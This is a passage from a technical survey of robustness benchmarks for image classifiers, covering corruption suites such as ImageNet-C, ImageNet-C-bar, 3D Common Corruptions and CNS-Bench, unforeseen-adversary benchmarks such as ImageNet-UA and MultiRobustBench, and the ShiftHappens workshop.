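| Brightness, new model | 26% | 28% | 32% | 38% | 50% | 174 |

The corruption error is 285/380 = 75% for fog and 174/290 = 60% for brightness, so the mean over the two is 67.5%. Dividing by AlexNet's error makes an error on brightness count more than an error on fog, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness.

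A low mCE can simply reflect a model that was more accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

Suppose the clean error rates in the invented example are 24% for the new model and 44% for AlexNet. The relative figure for fog is then (285 − 120)/(380 − 220), or about 103%. The new model makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet does, but fog raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

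Something similar happened with real networks:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell by almost a quarter, but corruptions added about as many errors for ResNet-50 as for AlexNet. Larger and more densely connected networks did better on both measures. DenseNet-121 had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite a higher clean error, so clean accuracy does not fully determine mCE.

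### How to make a new corruption family

Researchers have since added many corruptions to the original 15. The work usually involves six steps:

1. Choose a real cause, such as a lens out of focus or a video link that loses data.
2. Write the transformation, a program that changes any image the way this cause would.
3. Set the severities, often so that the new images are about as hard for an ordinary model as those of ImageNet-C.
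4. Check that people can still name the object. If they cannot, a wrong answer is not the model's fault.
5. Test that models fail in new ways. A corruption that ranks models exactly as an old one does adds computation but little information.
6. Freeze the images and release them with the code.

Researchers put their effort into different steps, depending on what they think ImageNet-C lacks.

### ImageNet-C-bar: corruptions unlike the originals

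By 2021, models were improving quickly on ImageNet-C, largely through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. These copies left out the 15 test corruptions, as the rules required. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that this was not enough. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained several networks with one simple type of augmentation each and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than an ordinary network. Those trained on overlaid, geometrically altered copies of an image did much better, and several shifted copies laid over each other look much like a blur.

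To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which describes each image as a list of numbers called features. They recorded how a transformation $t$ changes these features on average, and called the result $f(t)$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\ \big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|,$$

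where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transformations that the augmentation method can produce, and the average runs over random versions of the corruption. Only the closest augmentation counts. They chose this measure after training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero, so a few similar examples are enough.

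They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error across these combinations was above 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. It was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 candidate corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, all mild enough for people to interpret. They sampled 100,000 possible test sets of ten corruptions, each within one percentage point of ImageNet-C's difficulty for an ordinary network. They then ranked the candidates by how much each added to the distance from ImageNet-C and kept the top ten, which include checkerboards, sparkles, concentric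 waves and the rippling distortion of light through water. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed, so they did not choose corruptions to make particular augmentations perform badly.

The table gives average error rates for the same type of network, ResNet-50, trained in different ways. The last two columns, worked out from these rates, give the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points:

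| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (images repainted in other styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (several simple edits blended together) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
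| ANT (noise learned to fool the network) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (edits inside an image-processing network) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The gains in the last three rows are approximate, because those networks came from other papers with different training settings. Every method lost at least a third of its gain on the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C but more than four points apart on ImageNet-C-bar.

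Two further experiments support resemblance as the cause. Mintun and colleagues tested five strong models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the new corruptions and two did slightly worse. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on subsets of AugMix's transformations. Networks trained on about 100 transformations chosen for their similarity to the test corruptions did roughly one point better than those trained with full AugMix, while networks trained on the least similar ones did about five points worse.

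Resemblance to the test corruptions does not explain all the results, since Stylized-ImageNet lost two thirds of its gain although its repainted images look nothing like those corruptions. The distance measure is also imperfect. It classed blue noise as one of the ten "dissimilar" corruptions, but blue noise is conceptually close to impulse noise, and every augmentation method improved performance on it. A slightly different choice of corruptions would have noticeably changed the results. Without blue noise and checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely better than ordinary training at 57.4%.

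ImageNet-C-bar also largely skips the first of the six steps, since cameras rarely produce corruptions like its checkerboard pattern. It is a good check on whether a method has been fitted to ImageNet-C, but a poor guide to how a model will perform in the real world. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like any other data, with one group for developing methods and a dissimilar group for the final test. They consider Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions too similar to the original 15 to serve as that final test.

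### 3D Common Corruptions: adding depth

Kar and colleagues had a different complaint about ImageNet-C, which is that its corruptions ignore distance. Real fog hides a far hill more than a near tree, and a moving camera blurs close objects more than distant ones. Their suite has 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of each point in the scene. Fog, for example, follows a standard optical formula:

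$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1-t(x)\big), \qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the original value of pixel $x$, $A$ is the brightness of the surrounding light, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object, and $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog. To take invented numbers, let $\beta$ be 0.1 per metre and $A$ be 230. A pixel with a value of 120 becomes about 163 if the object is 5 metres away and about 225 if it is 30 metres away, where hardly anything but fog remains.

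Kar and colleagues set severities using SSIM, a measure of how much of an image's structure remains after a change. When a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted it until its average SSIM matched the counterpart's at each of the five levels. This makes the two suites comparable, although SSIM does not measure whether people can still name the object.

ImageNet photographs come without depth information, so a network called MiDaS estimates it. In a test on 1,280 images of indoor scenes with known depth, a model's errors under estimated and true depth had a correlation of 0.79. ImageNet also contains animals, landscapes and close-ups, for which the estimates may be worse. The version in RobustBench uses 12 corruptions, including near and far focus, flash, low light and video compression. Like ImageNet-C, it leaves out occlusion, which needs a full 3D model of the scene.

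Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their focus effects by comparing them with 200 images made in Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program. A model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. Both sets were still artificial, because labelled photographs with real defects are scarce.

For the fifth step, they measured to what extent different corruptions cause errors on the same images. The average correlation was 0.32 between two ImageNet-C corruptions, 0.28 between two new ones, and 0.30 between an old one and a new one. The new corruptions are therefore about as different from the old ones as the old ones are from each other. These figures come from a model that estimates surface orientation, one of the paper's two main tasks, not from a classifier.

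Kar and colleagues tested robust ImageNet classifiers from existing leaderboards, including several methods that Mintun and colleagues had examined. All made many errors, and the general trends were similar on ImageNet-C and the 3D corruptions. But the differences fit Mintun and colleagues' explanation. ANT was better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, while the two performed about equally on the 3D corruptions. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D corruptions.

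RobustBench added the 3D corruptions in May 2022 because, according to Croce and colleagues, they are more realistic and can show whether existing models have overfitted to ImageNet-C. But the leaderboard still ranked models by their ImageNet-C results, so a model that did well only on the old corruptions kept its rank.

### CNS-Bench: gradual changes from an image generator

Some image changes are hard to write as a formula. Snow, for example, can settle on an animal's back, cover the ground and change the light all at once. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce such changes in small steps. ImageNet-Cartoon had already covered a drawing style, and Continuously Changing Corruptions had covered gradual change. Both were part of Zimmermann and colleagues' 2022 workshop.

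Their method trains a small add-on to the generator, known as a LoRA adapter, for each combination of class and change. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's original parameters, the modified ones are

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\cdot\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}},$$

and raising $s$ from 0 to 2.5 takes a fox from clear weather into heavy snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the generation process, which fixes the layout, so the fox mostly keeps its shape and position. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, of which eight are styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are conditions such as snow, fog and sandstorm. Training the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors.

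An image generator can omit the object, so checking labels takes much more work for generated images than for blurred ones. Dünkel and colleagues combined four automatic checks into a filter that compares each image with a text description and with its unaltered version. On images labelled by people, this filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and 12% of the valid ones. An earlier type of filter removed 90% of the invalid images but also 36% of the valid ones, many of them difficult, which would have made the test too easy. Of 420,000 generated images, 192,168 passed the new filter. In a random sample of 300 of those, people found three that no longer showed the right object.

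Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table compares five of similar size that learned only from labelled ImageNet images, with AlexNet again set at 100:

| Network | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, strongest change | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 91% | 80% | 37.1 | 57.4 |
| DeiT3 | 91% | 79% | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 93% | 79% | 35.9 | 68.6 |
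| ResNet-152 | 89% | 73% | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| ViT | 87% | 69% | 56.9 | 92.6 |

They conclude that VMamba, a newer type of network, is the most robust of the five, which is true by the relative score, a measure of lost accuracy. ConvNeXt makes the fewest errors overall because it starts from a higher accuracy. A buyer who wants the most correct answers would therefore choose ConvNeXt, though VMamba would be of more interest to a researcher studying what makes networks degrade slowly.

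The ranking of models also depends on the strength of the change. With the painting style, ViT did better than the other networks at a low strength but worse at a high one. Dünkel and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. The mCE doesn't show this reversal because it adds up the errors at all five severities. They propose recording the failure point, the lowest strength at which a model mislabels a given image. With snow, failures accumulate gradually, but with the cartoon style many models fail abruptly at a strength of about 1.5. One explanation they suggest is that ImageNet has a "comic book" class. If so, the label reflects the drawing style, and a person might partly accept it.

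Generated snow may also be easier to classify than real snow. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the ten classes of OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by type of change. It classified about 95% of their generated weather images correctly up to a strength of 1.5. Its accuracy fell at higher strengths but stayed above the 68.4% it scored on the real weather photographs. They attribute the gap to other defects in those photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. If they are right, the generated images isolate the effect of weather better. But in real use, bad weather and poor image quality occur together, so the lower figure may be closer to what a user would experience.

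### Training on corruptions that resemble the test

There is a good defence of the methods Mintun and colleagues tested, even though their finding sounds like an accusation of cheating. A manufacturer that knows its cameras will face motion blur has every reason to train on motion blur or something that looks like it. The rule against doing so is there to keep the benchmark a measure of robustness to unknown corruptions, and was never meant as advice on how to build a product.

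Mintun and colleagues make part of this defence themselves: one simple augmentation can prepare a network for many complicated corruptions that look similar to it, and adding dissimilar augmentations does little harm. A broad mixture could therefore cover a large share of the corruptions in real photographs. AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their gains even on corruptions chosen to be different.

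Kar and colleagues' experiments support the same view. They took a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces and trained it further, first with ImageNet-C's corruptions and then with some of their own added. Lower errors are better:

| Training | ImageNet-C corruptions | 3D corruptions | After Effects images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruptions | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
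| ImageNet-C and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |

Training on ImageNet-C's corruptions reduced the error on those corruptions by 10%, but on the 3D ones by only 3%. With the 3D corruptions added to the training, the error on the After Effects images was 37% lower than at the start. The training data did not include those images, but it did include similar focus effects made with other software. The extra training made almost no difference on a separate set of ordinary photographs.

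Dünkel and colleagues got a similar result with a classifier. After they trained a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of their generated images and ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by two percentage points.

A good ImageNet-C score earned by training on augmentations similar to the test corruptions is therefore useful evidence that a model will cope with noise and blur in a camera's images. It is much weaker evidence that the model will cope with glare when used in a car. Mintun and colleagues give glare as an example of an important corruption that the standard tests could miss.

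## The case for attacks the model was not trained on

Attackers can change their methods after a developer releases a defence. Online advertisers, for example, alter pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained only on earlier adverts. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, use this example to argue that most robustness tests are too easy. On RobustBench, an author can train a network against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, the same type and budget that the test uses.

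Kang and colleagues want defences tested against unforeseen attacks, which are attacks that the defence's designers did not know about and that don't change how a person would correctly label the image. ImageNet-C has a similar rule against training on the test corruptions, but it applies them at random rather than searching for the worst case.

### The two versions of ImageNet-UA

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* announced the project in August 2019, with a score for robustness against a single unexpected attack. The research paper grew into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title, with different attacks and a different score, so an ImageNet-UA figure means little unless the version is clear.

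| | Early version (Kang and colleagues) | Later version (Kaufmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks | 4 | 18, including the original 4 |
| Attacks in the score | l1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow, Gabor | JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow, Gabor |
| Strengths | Six for each attack | Three, with the middle one used for the main score |
| Images | 100 ImageNet classes | All 1,000 classes |
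| Score | mUAR, relative to specially trained models | UA2, plain average accuracy |

The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all pixel changes. Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters its compressed form, and Gabor covers it with a striped noise pattern. Later additions include Wood, which overlays rings like those in timber, and Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons.

### How to build a fog attack

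In an ordinary Lp-bounded attack, the altered image is $x+\delta$. ImageNet-UA replaces the addition with a function $A$ that draws an effect on the image:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

The variables $\delta$ are now the settings of the effect, and the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to those settings rather than the pixels. A small change in the settings can therefore alter many pixels by a large amount.

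Fog is a good example. Graphics programmers often draw random fog with the diamond-square algorithm. It starts with a few values on a coarse grid, sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on finer and finer grids with smaller offsets. The result is a cloudy pattern to lay over the photograph. The attack turns this into a search:

1. Let the attacker choose values that the algorithm would normally draw at random.
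2. Write the whole drawing procedure as a differentiable function, so that a computer can work out how each value affects the classifier's loss.
3. Limit the values. In the later version, none may exceed 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the strength.
4. Run projected gradient descent on the values, for 80 steps in the later version.

Snow works similarly, and its settings include the brightness of individual snowflakes. Optimised flakes are often fainter than those in random snow, yet they cause more errors. Gradient search is essential to this. Accuracy was 7.2% with it, but 74.1% when Kaufmann and colleagues instead tried 1,000 random settings for each image.

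### Setting the strengths and working out the early score

A fog setting and an l-infinity budget have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues compared attacks by how hard they are to defend against. They adversarially trained separate ResNet-50 networks on each attack at a range of strengths. The adversarial training accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the best accuracy that any network trained on attack $A$ reached against $A$ at strength $\varepsilon$.

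At the weakest strength, a specialist's accuracy is within three points of 87%, the accuracy of an ordinary network on unaltered images. At the strongest, a specialist's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. Kang and colleagues repeatedly doubled the strength between these two limits and chose the six values whose ATAs were closest to those of the l-infinity attack.

The unforeseen attack robustness of a model $M$ compares its accuracy with that of the specialists:

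$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

Here is the calculation for Fog, with real ATAs and invented accuracies for a new model:

| Accuracy (%) at strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity specialists | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
| Fog specialists | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |
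| New model on Fog | 80 | 72 | 58 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 260 |

The new model's UAR for Fog is 100 × 260/449.6, or about 57.8. A score of 100 would mean that it is as robust to fog as networks trained on fog. The mUAR is the mean UAR over the six attacks.

The table also shows a weakness in the calibration. At strength 6, the highest, fog specialists still classify 64.7% of images correctly, compared with 12.9% for l-infinity specialists, so the top strength is a much harder test for l-infinity attacks than for fog. Dividing by the ATAs only partly corrects for this. The formula also gives more weight to the weaker strengths, where accuracies are high, because it adds up accuracies before dividing.

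Testing at several attack strengths prevents the mistake of judging a network robust from one mild test. Kang and colleagues show a network trained against l2 attacks that also seems to resist Elastic attacks at small distortions, but its accuracy collapses at larger ones.

### A stronger defence by one score, a weaker one by the other

The early version's most important result concerns l-infinity training. Each row below is a ResNet-50 that Kang and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes:

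| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, l-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the l-infinity score by 17 points and reduced the mUAR by almost five. Someone who tested only l-infinity attacks would have picked the network that was worse against the unseen attacks. Part of the drop in mUAR probably comes from lower clean accuracy, which also reduces accuracy under weak attacks. But clean accuracy cannot explain the whole drop, because the l2 network had a similar clean accuracy and a much higher mUAR.

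Even the best of these networks was far behind the specialists, which scored above 80, and often above 90, on the attacks they were trained on. Kang and colleagues also found that AugMix, which doesn't use adversarial training, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

### The later version

Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the comparison with specialists. Their score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy or UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks in the main set, written $\mathbf{A}$:

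$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

UA2 is easier to understand than mUAR because it is the share of images classified correctly, but attacks that are hard for every model now lower every model's score. A UA2 of 20 is not comparable to an mUAR of 20.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, l-infinity 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
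| ResNet-50, l-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, l2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, l-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely against l-infinity attacks but has nearly twice the UA2 of the ResNet-50 trained on them. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that UA2 measures something different from Lp robustness, although the two correlate among adversarially trained models. They also find the results for modern networks encouraging, because ordinary progress in image recognition had done little to improve Lp robustness.

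DINOv2's top result could be partly due to weak optimisation, the problem AutoAttack was designed to solve. DINOv2 is a large network that learned from unlabelled images and had no adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues measured its 15.3% accuracy with ordinary projected gradient descent. When they ran two of AutoAttack's attacks at the same budget, its accuracy fell to 0.0%, while that of the l-infinity ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. All eight attacks behind UA2 also use ordinary projected gradient descent, and the size of the effect will be unknown until someone optimises them equally well.

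Kaufmann and colleagues also recommend l2 training as a better baseline than l-infinity training, because ResNet-50 averages 13.9% accuracy across the eight attacks with l2 training and 10.0% with l-infinity. Their breakdown by attack makes this case look much weaker, since the entire advantage comes from JPEG, where the l2 network keeps 39.7% accuracy and the l-infinity network only 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the averages are 10.2% and 10.4%. The early version gives l2 training better support, since it raised scores on very different attacks such as Elastic and Snow, but the later version adds little to that.

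The new score differs from ImageNet-C partly because it searches for the worst case, not only because it uses other effects. With random settings for the same eight effects, the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 55.2% and the l2-trained one 43.2%, the same order as on ImageNet-C. With optimised settings, the order reverses, and the l2-trained network scores 13.9% to the ordinary one's 1.6%.

People can still recognise most of the attacked images. In a study with four raters per image, the majority chose the right label for 95.4% of unaltered images and about 91% of attacked ones. Glitch, which shifts colours within horizontal bars, was the exception, at 80.2%. Models probably can't reach a perfect UA2, but current ones are far below the human level.

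### MultiRobustBench: averages and worst cases

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, covering nine types at 20 strengths each. The types were attacks limited by the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, a colour shift, two ways of moving pixels, two JPEG attacks, and attacks limited by LPIPS. LPIPS measures how different two images are by comparing a trained network's internal features, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than those three norms do.

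Like Kang and colleagues, they compare each model with specialists, in this case small ResNet-18 networks that trained on the attack in question. But they divide separately for every attack $P$ at every strength. If $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the specialist's accuracy and $K$ is the set of attacks, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{avg}} = 100\times\mathbb{E}_{P\in K}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{worst}} = 100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)} .$$

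CR stands for competitiveness ratio, and $h$ is the model under test. For these calculations, $K$ also includes "no attack".

The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. They belong to different models:

| Leaderboard | Leading model's training | Clean accuracy | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks with learned noise, plus extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
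| Worst case | LPIPS attacks, plus a penalty for unstable features | 72.47% | 3.30 |

Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means that some attack reduces the accuracy of the top model by worst case to 3.3% or less, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The top three models by worst case ranked fourth to sixth by average and had the lowest clean accuracies on the leaderboard.

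Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. On elastic warping, the best model averaged only 38.48% of the specialists' accuracy. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and Dai and colleagues traced the drop to elastic attacks. Larger networks, which usually help against a single known attack, often did worse than smaller ones on the full set of attacks.

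The alarming worst-case figure reflects stronger attacks as well as new kinds of attack. The l-infinity attacks go up to a budget of 0.1, or about 25/255, more than three times the 8/255 that the models trained on, and the l2 attacks go up to five times the usual budget. Bartoldson's group found that attacks at 8/255 already make some images unrecognisable to people, and the strongest attacks in MultiRobustBench probably do too. Comparing with specialists reduces this problem, but a specialist that trains on heavily distorted images may learn cues that a person would not accept as the object.

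Computing time limits the benchmark as well. Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the norm-based tests, and they left out ImageNet because the full set would take too long.

### What must hold for robustness to reach an unseen attack

Three of the same researchers, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, had already worked on the theory in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). They describe a developer who trains against a source threat model $S$ but will face a target threat model $T$. They call the attacker unforeseen if $T$ allows everything in $S$ and more. Fog fits this definition if $T$ contains both the pixel changes from training and the foggy images.

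Write $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ for the model's expected worst-case loss under each threat model, and $\hat{L}_S(f)$ for the loss the developer can measure on the training images. The total shortfall then splits in two:

$$L_T(f)-\hat{L}_S(f) = \underbrace{L_T(f)-L_S(f)}_{\text{new attacks}} + \underbrace{L_S(f)-\hat{L}_S(f)}_{\text{new images}} .$$

Earlier theory covered the part due to new images. For the part due to new attacks, Dai and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier $g$. They define the variation of the features under a threat model $N$ as

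$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2 ,$$

which is the largest distance between the features of two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. Their main result implies that

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\leq \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T),$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the output of $g$ can change as the features change, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with that output.

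The worst image that $T$ allows and the worst that $S$ allows both belong to $T$, so their features can be no further apart than the maximum in the definition. The final classifier multiplies that distance by at most $\sigma$, and the loss multiplies it by at most $\rho$. With $\rho=1$, $\sigma=2$ and a variation of 0.1, the unseen attacks can add at most 0.2 to the loss.

The developer cannot measure variation under attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so Dai and colleagues need a further condition. They call it an expansion function, and it limits the variation under $T$ once the variation under $S$ is known. If such a function exists, keeping the features stable during training also protects against the unseen attack. This is plausible when the new attack resembles the old one, for instance a budget of 9/255 after training at 8/255. It is much less plausible for warping, because moving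 a sharp edge by one pixel can change a colour value by 200 steps, and features that are stable under changes of eight steps may not be stable under such a large change. The theory cannot show that the condition holds for a particular future attack.

Variation regularisation is a training method that penalises a model when its features differ too much between attacked versions of the same image. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with training on LPIPS attacks and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes. It raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%. The model with the best worst-case score on MultiRobustBench uses the same combination and scores 3.30, compared with 3.04 for LPIPS training alone. These gains are small, and the method is far from a general defence.

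### Once the attacks are public

One objection is that an attack is no longer unforeseen once a benchmark publishes the code for it. Any developer can then train on the Wood and Kaleidoscope attacks and report a high score that would not carry over to new attacks.

The benchmarks rely mainly on rules to keep test attacks out of training. Kang and colleagues advise against adversarial training with the six test attacks but encourage training with others. Kaufmann and colleagues bar defences from using the test attacks and set aside 11 others for tuning. They also require defences to let the attacker compute gradients. MultiRobustBench accepts models trained on some of its attacks and lists the share of its attacks that each model's training covered. That share is 8.84% for the model ranked first by average.

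These rules have the same weakness as ImageNet-C's, because a held-out attack can closely resemble one that is allowed. The tuning set includes Whirlpool, which twists parts of the image, and Klotski, which slides blocks of it around. Both have much in common with Elastic, which is in the test. Polkadot's coloured circles are similarly close to Kaleidoscope's polygons. If attacks behave like the corruptions that Mintun's group studied, training on similar attacks would raise a model's score without preparing it for very different ones. The rules also depend on honest reporting, because a trained network contains no record of the attacks used to train it.

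New attacks are a better remedy than stricter rules. Dai and colleagues planned to add attacks to MultiRobustBench as researchers invented them. An attack that appears after a model's release cannot have influenced the model's training. Keeping some test attacks secret would have a similar effect, but outsiders could not check whether those attacks were well made.

A developer has no reason to ignore a published attack. Attackers can read the same papers, which is why Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge, where the defender knows some attacks but not all, more realistic than no knowledge. The natural response is to keep training the model as new attacks appear. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai and other co-authors found that training an existing model further on a new attack weakens its resistance to earlier ones. Their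 remedy resembles variation regularisation, but it penalises how far an attack moves the network's logits instead of its internal features.

Continual training changes what a benchmark should measure. For an ad blocker that receives regular updates, the damage depends on accuracy when a new attack appears, the time until the next update, and any loss of resistance to old attacks. ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench both test a finished model once, so they measure only the first of these.

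## ShiftHappens: a benchmark built from outside contributions

Each benchmark described so far came from a single research team, which chose the corruptions or attacks itself. In 2022, Roland Zimmermann, Julian Bitterwolf, Evgenia Rusak, Steffen Schneider, Matthias Bethge, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Hein tried to build one by asking the whole field for tests. They organised a workshop called "Shift happens", held on 22 July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hein also co-developed AutoAttack.

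Zimmermann and colleagues thought that existing tests provided too little information beyond clean accuracy. Models that do well on ordinary ImageNet photographs also tend to do well on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The organisers hoped that people working on robustness, adaptation and the detection of unknown classes would contribute datasets that measure something clean accuracy doesn't already capture.

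### The plan and the rules

The main product would be a free software package, `shifthappens`, that held every accepted test and ran a model through all of them. Zimmermann and colleagues promised to test current and future models themselves and publish the results as scorecards. Each scorecard would show a model's robustness, detection of unknown classes, consistency, and calibration (how closely its confidence matches its accuracy) side by side, so a weakness in one area would stay visible.

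A suite built from other people's datasets can easily get the credit due to their creators, so the organisers planned a LaTeX command to cite every contribution and the older datasets behind it. LaTeX is the typesetting software that most researchers in the field use. Contributors could also become co-authors of a joint paper on the suite.

The organisers asked for submissions on four topics:

- robustness to domain shifts, meaning labelled images that show some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a new setting, preferably one that matters in practice;
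- out-of-distribution detection, using images that contain no object from those classes;
- new robustness datasets that measure something less usual, such as whether a model's answers are consistent or whether it relies on misleading cues in the background;
- new model characteristics, meaning metrics that bring out the strengths, weaknesses or peculiarities of a model, if necessary on existing images.

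According to Shift Happens' *Call for Submissions*, a full submission consisted of a two-to-four-page report and code. Researchers who had only an idea could send a shorter abstract for feedback, but these abstracts would not be added to the suite. The organisers also welcomed previously published datasets, since a useful test might be known to only one community.

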